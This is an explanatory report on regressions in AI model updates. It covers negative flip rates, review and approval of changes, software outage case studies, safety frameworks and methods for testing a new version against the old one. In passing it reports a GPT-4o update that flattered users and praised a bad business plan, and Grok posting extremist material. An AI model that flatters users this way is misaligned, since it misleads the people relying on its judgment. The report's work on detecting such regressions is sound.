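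They used two prompting methods, UMBRELA and EXAM. With UMBRELA, they asked for a grade directly. With EXAM, they first had a model write a set of questions for each query, then asked how well the passage answered each question and derived the grade from those scores. They counted a regression, or negative flip, whenever the older version matched the human grade exactly and the newer one did not.

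The study describes its regression rates as shares of the older model's correct judgments, but they make sense only as shares of all judgments. Between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, for example, accuracy with UMBRELA fell by 20 points on one set of queries and 22 on the other. Losing 28% of GPT-4o mini's correct judgments could have lowered accuracy by 17 points at most. The table gives the published rates with UMBRELA and an estimate of what they mean for judgments that the older version had got right, based on its average accuracy across the two sets:

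| Upgrade | Regressions as a share of all judgments | Approximate share of the older version's correct judgments lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 22.6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 5% |

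Yu and colleagues conclude that major upgrades can be very disruptive and that minor ones can be more stable. The largest and smallest losses in the table support this conclusion, but the results in between fit it less well. Gemini Flash lost fewer correct judgments going from 2.5 to 3.5 than Llama did going from 3 to 3.1, so a version number is a poor measure of how much a company has changed a model.

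The worst result also spans more than one update, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 mini between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. The study tested all three on the 2019 queries, and accuracy fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o mini to 45.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and 35.6% for GPT-5 mini. About half the decline had happened before GPT-5 mini was released.

Regression rates fell across Gemini Flash versions 3.5 to 3.8, gradually declining to 2.3% at the last update with UMBRELA. This is evidence against the idea that a model family becomes more fragile as it ages. But Google released these versions within three and a half months in 2026, so each update may have changed the model less than the one before. Accuracy also did not improve steadily, since on the 2019 queries it peaked at 48.3% with version 3.6 and was 46.7% with version 3.8.

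The Llama result shows that an upgrade can cause many regressions while improving accuracy overall. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of all judgments from correct to incorrect, and moving back did the same to 21.8%. The upgrade therefore raised accuracy by 15.1 points. Reverting to a less accurate version always loses more correct answers than the upgrade did. Here, a developer who reverted to recover the 6.7% would lose more than three times as many correct judgments.

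The prompting method also affected the regression rate. For the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash, the rate was 4.8% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. For GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, it was 28.0% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. The same upgrade can therefore look safe in one application and harmful in another, so it is difficult to assign a single regression rate to an update.

Some of the smaller rates may include random variation. The researchers ran each Gemini Flash version three times and found that average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. But individual judgments can change in both directions while the average stays the same, and the study does not report how often that happened between identical runs. These random changes could account for part of the 2.3% rate, but they matter little for the 28% rate.

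Formatting was a minor cause, unlike in the 2023 dispute over GPT-4's programming. The researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify 4,933 regressions from UMBRELA, and it classified 4.6% as answers in the wrong format and 31.3% as giving too much weight to one aspect of the passage. A manual check of 50 regressions from the whole analysis matched its classifications. Most of the measured regressions therefore seem to be real changes in judgment, although the classifier was one of the models under study.

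Yu and colleagues did not measure use or review, so their study cannot test the hypothesis directly. It is evidence against a simple version, in which the most carefully reviewed releases regress least. A new generation normally gets more review than a minor update, yet the two largest regression rates in the table came from generational changes. Companies do not review a new model for every task customers built around the old one, and grading search results is a specialized task.

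### The version of the hypothesis that fits best

High use makes a regression easier to detect and increases the number of people it affects, which is enough to explain why the known cases cluster in popular products. The evidence does not support the claim that high use makes an individual update more likely to regress, or that a version's age causes regressions.

A narrower claim about review is that regressions get through when a change affects behavior that the company's tests do not cover. This fits the flattering GPT-4o update and Anthropic's caching bug better, and it can also explain failures in new models, which get a lot of review but change many behaviors at once. However, almost any failure can look like a missing test in hindsight. To test the claim fairly, someone would have to record before release which behaviors a review covered, then compare regression rates for covered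 and uncovered behaviors.

Heavy use can justify more review even if it does not raise the failure rate. If an update has a 5% chance of harming one user in 1,000, the expected number of people harmed is 50 for a model with a million users and 25,000 for one with 500 million.

To settle the original hypothesis, companies would have to release records that they now mostly keep private:

- every change that reached users, including unannounced ones, with its date and the layer it affected
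- the number of users and conversations exposed to each version
- the tests each change had to pass, and the candidates that failed them
- the rate of negative flips on a fixed set of prompts, compared with the version each change replaced
- every reversal or repair, including those that users never noticed

Records of rejected updates matter because effective review catches failures before release. Without those records, a company that stopped ten bad updates would look the same as one that never produced any.

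Even complete records could be misleading, because companies presumably give more review to changes they consider risky. Heavily reviewed updates might then fail more often than others even if the review helped prevent failures. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing half of its minor updates to receive the full set of tests it uses for a new model, then checking both halves in the same way after release. Measuring negative flips on thousands of prompts would give much more information about each update than recording whether the company reversed it, so the experiment might need dozens of updates instead of hundreds.

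## Deciding how much review an update gets and who approves it

Companies cannot wait for such an experiment before deciding how to review their next update. Software engineers have long faced the same decision, and some have published detailed accounts of outages caused by changes that got past review. These accounts show how companies misjudge which changes need testing. They are of limited help in deciding what to test in an AI model, because everyone agrees that a crash is a problem, but not everyone agrees that a more flattering model is.

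### What the 70% figure measures

Engineers often say that roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system. The figure appears in Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, the company's approach to running large services. The chapter doesn't give the number of outages, their dates or the method behind the figure. It also counts a new type of user traffic as a change, which no review of updates could prevent.

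Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, is the closest thing to supporting data. New versions of programs triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes triggered 31%, together 68%. Google published only percentages, and its "top eight" triggers add up to 100%. It may therefore have dropped rarer triggers before calculating the shares, which would put the true combined share below 68%.

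Subbu, in *Incidents*, reported a lower figure for another company, attributing about a third of the impact of its incidents to changes, and about half of that third to software deployments. Change was still the most common trigger. The figure may be lower partly because Subbu measured impact instead of counting outages, and partly because the categories differed.

These figures don't measure the risk of a single change, which also depends on how many changes each company made. If Google had made ten configuration changes for every new program version, each configuration change would have been about one-twelfth as likely as a new version to cause an outage (3.1 against 37). A company could reasonably review each configuration change less, but if it skipped review altogether, it would leave unchecked the changes that cause nearly a third of its outages.

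### Configuration changes that escaped the checks on code

CrowdStrike's failure of July 2024 began with a file that the company did not consider code. Its Falcon sensor, a security program, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the sensor extensively and put them through Microsoft's certification program. Between versions, it sent out small files describing new kinds of attack, which let it respond quickly without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these files crashed Windows:

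- **February 2024:** CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for detecting attacks. The template had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values.
- **Testing and early use:** All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The first few files sent to customers did the same.
- **July 19:** A new file required a specific match in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator approved it because the validator also assumed that there would be 21 values. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

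Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. None of the earlier files had used the faulty field, so their success was weak evidence that this one would work. The file's status as configuration data rather than code, which CrowdStrike described correctly, was a poor predictor of how much damage it could do. The company now tests each new file in its configuration system, releases it in stages, and lets customers choose when to receive these updates.

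Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. Its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used the results to build a file for its bot detector, a machine learning model that judges whether visitors are human. The detector normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file over that limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. Cloudflare (2025) reports that core traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the failures began.

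The engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, but its effect was sudden because Cloudflare rebuilt the bot file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network at once. It did this to react quickly to new bots. The company also trusted the file because its own systems had produced it. Afterward, it promised to check such files as strictly as it checks input from users.

Google Cloud had made nearly the opposite mistake five months earlier. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the company released new code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout. On June 12 a policy change containing blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and triggered the fault. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have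 exposed the problem in staging.

A system prompt is much like a configuration file. An engineer can edit it in minutes, and the edit can affect every conversation. A model that has passed its tests may not remain safe under a slightly different prompt. *Making “Push on Green” a Reality* (Klein, Betser and Monroe, 2014) explains that a configuration change at Google needed "substantially simpler" tests and approvals when it reused a program that had already passed. It also warns that configuration changes can cause failures just as new programs can. Simpler review therefore makes sense only if the earlier tests covered whatever the new configuration makes the program do.

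When a change's label determines how much review it gets, developers also have an incentive to relabel it. Google says developers responded to strict launch reviews with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates". An AI company that reserves its strictest review for new models creates the same incentive. OpenAI's "Update" heading for GPT-5.3 Instant, a new model, shows how unreliable such labels are, although nothing suggests that the company chose it to avoid review. Basing the amount of review on what a change could do to users is safer.

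### Ownership as a measurable risk

Companies also have to decide who should approve a change. The obvious choice is someone who knows the affected part well. Researchers have tested whether software with a clear owner has fewer defects.

In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each binary (a compiled program file), they calculated each developer's share of the changes. They used the largest share as the binary's ownership score and called anyone with less than 5% a minor contributor. If Ana made 80 of 100 changes and five colleagues made four each, the binary had an ownership score of 80% and five minor contributors.

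They then compared these measures with the number of faults found before and after release, using rank correlation, which shows whether two quantities tend to rise together. Binaries with more minor contributors had more faults. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023) notes that this result held after the researchers accounted for size, complexity and the amount of recent change. These controls matter because large, complicated programs tend to have both more developers and more faults. Moving the 5% threshold anywhere between 2% and 10% made little difference.

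Bird and colleagues recommended reviewing minor contributors' changes more carefully. They were interested in ownership partly because managers can change it, according to the paper's opening page (reproduced in Bacchelli, *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*). A company can decide who is responsible for each part of an operating system, even though it cannot easily make the system smaller.

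Later studies disagree about how general the result is. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects and found a weak relationship at best. Size explained much of it. In Eclipse JDT, the correlation between minor contributors and faults fell from 0.77 to 0.47 after they controlled for size. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) covers nine projects at the company Brightsquid. The number of minor contributors mattered little there, but a high ownership score was associated with better code.

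Studies measure ownership differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. *Code Ownership* (2024) points out that some researchers count changes while others count lines. The size of the unit of code matters too. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) examined individual files and directories in four Microsoft products. Few people work on any one file, so they raised the threshold for a minor contributor to 50%. They confirmed that ownership was related to quality, but warned that correlation does not establish cause. Code that already has problems may need help from more people.

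Greiler and colleagues also used ownership to predict which files had bugs. About 74% of the files they flagged had bugs, but they flagged only 38% of all the files with bugs. It is therefore reasonable to give weakly owned files extra review, but not to skip that review just because a file has strong ownership.

Reviewers' knowledge also seems to matter. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* found that, in six releases of the Qt and OpenStack software, components were more likely to have defects after release when a larger proportion of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Requiring another approval may add little if the approver doesn't understand the change.

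These studies concern ordinary code, and their results may not carry over to AI models. A reward signal can affect conversations its owner never considered, so even an owner who knows the signal well may not know all its effects. Still, a company could easily record who has changed each reward signal and each part of a system prompt, then check whether those with many occasional editors cause more regressions. An owner also needs the authority to stop a release. The Model Behavior team's warning about HH did not prevent the launch.

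### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in an October 2013 order.

The unused code, called Power Peg, was still on Knight's servers. It had relied on another part of the program to detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that part in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused the flag that had activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to.

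When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it no longer received confirmation that orders had been filled. Knight's system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Before trading began, the system had sent staff 97 emails with an error message mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

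A second person comparing the servers would probably have found the missing update. An owner responsible for removing Power Peg could have eliminated the danger years earlier. The old instructions that made Grok post extremist material in 2025 were also in deprecated code. AI companies can accumulate other leftovers, such as a prompt line written for a retired model or a reward for a discontinued personality. If each has a named owner and an expiry date, it stays active only if someone decides to renew it.

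### Which model updates get a safety report

AI companies publish the most about new models and the least about routine changes. In May 2025, OpenAI said that it wrote system cards for big new launches and checked potentially frontier models for severe risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. By its count, GPT-4o had received five major updates in its first year, focused on personality and helpfulness. The following cases show how coverage has varied:

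| Kind of release | Example | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| New generation | GPT-5, August 2025 | Full system card |
| New version within a generation | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025; GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Addendum to an earlier system card |
| New ability for an existing model | Image generation in GPT-4o, March 2025 | Addendum |
| Retraining for sensitive conversations | GPT-5, October 2025 | Addendum, 24 days after the update |
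| Retraining for personality and helpfulness | GPT-4o, April 2025 | None at release; a postmortem after the rollback |
| Changes to prompts, effort and context handling | Claude Code, March and April 2026 | None at release; a postmortem after complaints |

A report can also arrive too late to help people decide whether to use a model. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later.

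The amount of documentation has depended more on how novel a release is than on how many people it affects. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, which are more likely to appear in a new generation of models than after an adjustment to tone. It works poorly for flattery or forgetfulness, which small updates can also cause. Even for a prompt edit, a dated paragraph stating what changed, which tests the update passed and what got worse would help users considerably.

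### When a company has to evaluate a model again

The companies' safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks, also have rules for updated models. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers an update if the updated model could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

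The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment when a model had become notably more capable. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Another was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.1 did not meet the threshold but evaluated it anyway. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for reassessing later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

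Companies revise these policies, so anyone judging a release needs the edition in force on its release date. In all three editions, re-evaluation depends mainly on increases in capability. An update that makes a model more flattering but no more capable could therefore avoid a new assessment under all of them. The six-month rule could catch it only by coincidence. Frameworks for severe risks were not meant to control tone, so a company needs a separate rule for behavior.

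The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering updates. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories must give regulators a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think this justification no longer holds. Further post-training or access to new tools can provide such grounds. When a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the change.

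A signatory must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. The code's transparency chapter requires companies to keep documentation up to date and to keep old versions for ten years after a model enters the market.

These duties would still not cover many behavioral regressions. The code requires companies to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to public health, so the code could cover severe sycophancy. It almost certainly would not cover a model that merely forgot why it had edited a file.

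California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, so a company has considerable room to decide that a retrained default model does not qualify, even if hundreds of millions of people notice the difference.

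### A worked review table

The documented failures suggest different checks for different layers. The following rules would address most of them:

| Change | Checks before release | Approver | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including new training data or rewards | Comparison with the current version on intended and unrelated behavior; long conversations; safety tests; hands-on testing | The owner of model behavior and the safety lead, either of whom can refuse | Changes to data and rewards, results, objections and the reason for overruling any |
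| System prompt | The same tasks with and without each new line, on every model that will receive it | The prompt's owner and someone who knows the affected model | Old and new text, author, reason and expiry date |
| Settings, such as thinking time or routing | An automatic check of every value; quality on difficult tasks as well as on average | The product owner, plus the owner of model behavior if quality falls | Old and new values, the loss accepted and the notice given to users |
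| Serving software and harness | The same requests through the old and new software, on every type of chip; long and interrupted sessions | The component's owner, plus the owner of model behavior if answers differ | The version running on each platform and any differences in output |

The company should also set each check's pass mark before it sees the results.

A change that affects several layers should get all the relevant checks. Anthropic's caching change, for example, altered what the model could remember, though it seemed to affect only speed and cost. These rules would have required an engineer to compare complete sessions before and after a long break, over several messages, and the owner of model behavior would have seen the difference.

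OpenAI's accidental cut to Extended thinking would have needed only the automatic check of settings, whereas HH would have needed the full set of checks for new weights. The people who thought HH felt off might not have stopped it, but whoever overruled them would have had to write down why.

Written rules don't prevent unapproved changes if an employee can bypass them, which xAI said happened with Grok in May 2025. The release system itself has to reject those changes. Klein and colleagues describe an automated system at Google that released a configuration change only if it affected specified files and had approvals from the right people.

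How strictly to apply the table also depends on how many people the change would reach before anyone could detect a fault, and how completely the company could undo it. An edit to a prompt that only staff can use may need only one reviewer. The same edit needs more reviewers if it reaches every ChatGPT user. The company could reverse it in minutes, but a subtle fault could go unnoticed for weeks. A change that deletes users' stored memories deserves the strictest review even if it affects few people, because restoring the old software would not bring the memories back.

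No published trial shows that a table like this reduces regressions. Because it is built from known failures, it will probably look good when applied to them. Google warns that a launch checklist can grow arbitrarily long as past problems are added, including some that are of little use. A company should therefore record which checks find real faults and remove those that never do, except checks against rare but very serious harm.

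### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical device regulators have faced a related problem. An AI program that reads scans may improve with new data, but a manufacturer that had to seek permission for every retraining would rarely update it. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

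In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a change plan with three parts. The first describes the planned modifications, which should be few and specific. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, covering data, retraining, performance and the release procedure. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. Changes outside the plan generally need a new application if they could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

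OpenAI's periodic adjustments to thinking time would suit this approach. A plan could contain:

- **Permitted changes:** OpenAI may lower Standard thinking time by up to 10% in any three months. It may not lower Extended.
- **Protocol:** Before each change, staff run a fixed set of difficult tasks and confirm that every other setting is unchanged. If the success rate falls by more than one percentage point, they stop.
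- **Impact assessment:** Most users would get faster answers, but people with difficult mathematical or programming problems might get worse ones. Repeated small cuts could add up, so staff compare each new version with the original as well as with the latest.

The numbers are invented, but a plan like this would let OpenAI make small adjustments quickly while ruling out the change that caused trouble in January 2026. The limit on cumulative change matters because twelve cuts of 5% would each seem minor but together leave only 54% of the original thinking time.

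Unlike a chatbot, a scan reader has a stated medical purpose, and its manufacturer can compare its answers with diagnoses. People use chatbots for almost anything, so no company could list all the behavior that retraining might affect. Advance approval therefore suits settings, serving software and narrow prompt edits better than new reward signals. The FDA authorizes a device manufacturer's plan, whereas an AI company that wrote and approved its own plan would gain speed and a useful record but no independent check.

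### When review delays a repair

Heavy review can make a product less reliable. Klein and colleagues call Google's code review "at-times draconian" and accept that it can slow releases. Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues that companies instinctively slow down after an outage, which makes further failures more likely.

Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe an example in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. In March 2022, Google removed a database field after engineers had deleted every use of it from the code. But one part of the payments system received updates slowly and was still running an older version that needed the field, so customers could not complete their purchases. More frequent releases would have made that mismatch less likely.

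Slow review also encourages companies to combine changes. A release with ten changes contains 45 pairs that might interact badly. If engineers release the changes one at a time, the last can still interact with the nine before it, but when a new fault appears, they can check the latest change first. However, separating changes costs more in model training than in ordinary code because each version may need its own training run and tests.

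Whether a repair should wait for review depends on the harm on each side. Suppose the existing fault harms *h* people a day and review would take *d* days. Without review, the repair has a probability *p* of introducing a new fault, and review lowers it to *q*. The new fault would harm *H* people a day for *t* days. Review is worth the wait if:

(*p* − *q*) × *H* × *t* > *h* × *d*

For example, suppose a fault harms 10,000 people a day. Reviewing the repair for two days allows 20,000 person-days of harm. If review lowers the risk of a new fault from 5% to 2%, and that fault would harm 100,000 people a day for four days, review prevents an expected 12,000 person-days of harm, so the company should release the repair immediately. But if the new fault would take 15 days to find and correct, as Anthropic's caching bug did, review prevents an expected 45,000 person-days, so the company should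 review the repair first. This calculation treats all harm as equally serious, which is reasonable for slow answers but not for advice that could endanger someone's life.

Faster detection and easier reversal can therefore justify lighter review. Cloudflare adopted a version of this policy after its 2025 outages and now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic monitoring, as it does for software. For Workers, its service that runs customers' programs, Cloudflare sends changes to free customers first and moves more slowly with the most critical groups. Careful release does not have to be slow, since this system still started more than 50 deployments in one week.

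Releasing an AI model update to free users first may be unfair, because some of them may rely on the model for personal advice and have no alternative. When the risk is emotional harm, paying business customers are not necessarily the group that most needs protection.

The amount of review can also depend on how reliable the service has been recently. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends an error budget, which is a limit on how much a service may fail in a given period. A target of 99.99% availability allows about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up its budget, engineers stop releasing changes, except for urgent security repairs and fixes for the errors. An AI company could set a similar limit on the share of sampled conversations with a particular fault, such as flattery, although graders would disagree about flattery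 more often than engineers disagree about downtime.

An exception for urgent repairs needs its own controls, or people will use it for ordinary changes. For example, a single owner could release an emergency prompt edit that expires after a few days unless a second reviewer approves it. The owner could then act on a Sunday night, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's system prompt, without the temporary instruction becoming permanent by accident.

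## Testing an update against the version it replaces

Whoever approves an update, urgent or not, needs to know what it makes worse as well as what it improves. An average score can rise even when some answers get worse, so a company has to compare the two versions' answers one by one.

### Counting negative flips

Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on 10,000 prompts with known correct answers, and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, or from 8,000 correct answers to 8,400. If the new version fails on 6% of the prompts the old version got right, it gets 480 of them wrong and 7,520 right. To reach 8,400, it must also get right 880 of the 2,000 prompts the old version got wrong. Average accuracy reflects only the net gain of 400, but anyone who relied on one of the 480 lost answers is worse off.

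The 6% is the negative flip rate, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong. Some researchers divide by all cases instead, which gives 4.8% here. Yan, Xiong and colleagues did this in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which proposed the measure for computer vision. Xie and colleagues applied it to language processing in 2021, as Sheng and Lu note in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026).

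*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study done at Apple, measured flips in language models that the researchers had fine-tuned for particular tasks. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet the answers to 10.3% of all questions flipped from right to wrong.

The researchers then trained the new version further to reduce these flips. They trained the model to imitate the old version on tokens it predicted wrongly and the new version on the rest. This cut the flips by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Some of the reduction must come from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has less room for flips. The method helped much less when the new version was far better than the old one. It can also pass on the old version's faults, so a company trying to remove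 flattery would not want to use it on replies to bad business plans.

Echterhoff and colleagues extended the measure to generated text, which is rarely just right or wrong. They scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary and counted a flip whenever the new model scored lower than the old one. Llama 2 scored lower than Llama 1 on 49% of the dialogues, although its average score was slightly higher. A one-word difference can count as a flip, so they also measured the average size of the losses.

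### Trying to predict which answers will flip

No company can test every request in advance. Sheng and Lu asked whether cheap signals could identify the answers most likely to flip. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open models, plus the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. For the five main updates, the flip rates as shares of the old version's correct answers were:

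| Test | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA, harder multiple-choice questions | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| HumanEval, programming | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP, programming | 10.1% | 14.0% |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 combinations of update and test. The highest regression rate came from a Mistral update that improved accuracy on MATH by 1.8 points, even though the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old version had solved. Some regressions are probably on problems the old version had guessed correctly, particularly on GPQA, where accuracy was close to the 25% that guessing would achieve.

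The simplest signal was the new version's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer. Other signals compared the two versions, such as how much higher a probability the new version gave its answer than the old version did. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so guessing would score 0.5.

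Confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.42 on HumanEval for the Gemma update, which is worse than guessing. Comparisons between versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming, but no signal worked best for every task and update. The high MMLU-Pro scores also depend on already knowing which of the old version's answers were right. Without that knowledge, confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.63.

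The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. They chose three examples after seeing the results, and only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems. Such risk signals may help a company decide which answers people should read first, but the company still has to compare the versions.

### Separating a real change from chance

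Random variation between runs also produces flips. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question, two runs of the same version will give a right answer and then a wrong one 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). If it is right half the time, this happens 25% of the time. Testers should therefore compare the old version with itself first, as Chen and colleagues did in 2023.

Testers can also ask each question several times. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave each version of two small open models 2,000 questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the newer version did reliably better on about 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%.

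Comparing one answer from each Llama version missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). Of the 329 changes it flagged, 83 (25%) were not reliable. Cacioli describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged questions, but the 83 are about 5% of the unchanged questions.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same mixture in OpenAI's commercial models. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a change as reliable only if it was statistically significant and moved the chance of a correct answer by at least 20 percentage points. All nine comparisons (three upgrades on three benchmarks) included both reliable gains and losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, accuracy on difficult mathematics rose by 7.3 percentage points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 6% of the problems. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks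 that were neither very easy nor impossible for the models, so ordinary requests might show fewer changes.

They report that comparing one answer from each version detected none of the 457 reliable changes, which was inevitable because a difference between two single answers can never be statistically significant. In their detailed counts, 87 of the 202 reliable losses (43%) showed up in a single draw as a change from right to wrong. The draw contained 175 such changes, so only about half were reliable losses.

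Collecting fifty answers per question is expensive, so a company could ask each question once, then repeat the questions whose answers appeared to flip and a random sample of the rest. It should judge the repeated questions only by their new answers, because some of the flips in the first round happened by chance.

Using the same prompts for both versions also makes the average more precise, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. In the example of 10,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the four-point gain is 3.3 to 4.7 points. If each version had answered a different set of 10,000 prompts, the interval would be 2.9 to 5.1, and it would take more than twice as many prompts to match the paired test's precision.

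Testers can also average results over groups of related cases, called slices. *CASPER* (2026) cites an argument by Ma and colleagues that slices suit language models better than single cases, which vary too much, or one overall score, which hides too much. For example, in Cacioli's results, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law. A company should choose its slices before testing, since about five in 100 unchanged slices will show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% level.

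### When the model does something different

Some changes concern what the model does with a request, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple drift statistic for these outcomes:

drift = requests with a different outcome / all requests

Suppose both versions refuse 300 of 10,000 requests, but the new one refuses 120 that the old one answered and answers 120 that the old one refused. The refusal rate is 3% for both versions, while the drift, the share of requests they handle differently, is 240/10,000, or 2.4%. Testers can read those 240 cases. Some may be improvements, so a drift above zero is not itself a failure.

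Abbas and colleagues point out that the statistic does not detect a change in content when the outcome stays the same. For example, in April 2025, a version of GPT-4o that praised a bad business plan and one that criticized it would both have counted as answering.

### Testing conduct that has no answer key

To test flattery or coldness, a company needs a written standard and graders who apply it to both versions. The graders should see the two replies in random order, without knowing which version wrote which. OpenAI had no specific sycophancy test before the April 2025 release, but such a test is not hard to design. The following comparisons would cover the main kinds of regression described so far:

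| Behavior | Test prompts | What to compare | Opposite fault to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The same weak plan, presented as the user's or a stranger's | Whether the verdict depends on whose plan it is | Harsh criticism of good plans |
| Emotional reliance | A lonely user who wants the chatbot to replace friends | Whether the reply encourages this | Coldness toward ordinary affection |
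| Refusal | Harmful requests, and harmless ones with similar wording | How often each version refuses either kind | Refusing too much or too little |
| Style | Ordinary requests, with and without formatting instructions | Length, compliance and words that have become more common | Stiff, repetitive answers |
| Long conversations | Simulated users who disagree, change the subject or return after a break | Every reply, and whether earlier facts survive | Clinging to outdated information |

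The last column is there because a model that criticizes everything would do well on a test that contained only bad plans.

Counting which words had become more common could have drawn attention to the rise in mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models. Tests of formatting need both a strict and a loose score, as the 2023 dispute over GPT-4's code showed. Xu and Wu found that compliance with instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored certain differences in format.

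OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025. According to OpenAI, the mental health test checks for disallowed replies to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. At first these tests used fixed conversations. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, the company added simulated users whose next message depends on the model's last reply. It then graded every reply instead of only the final one, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) explains.

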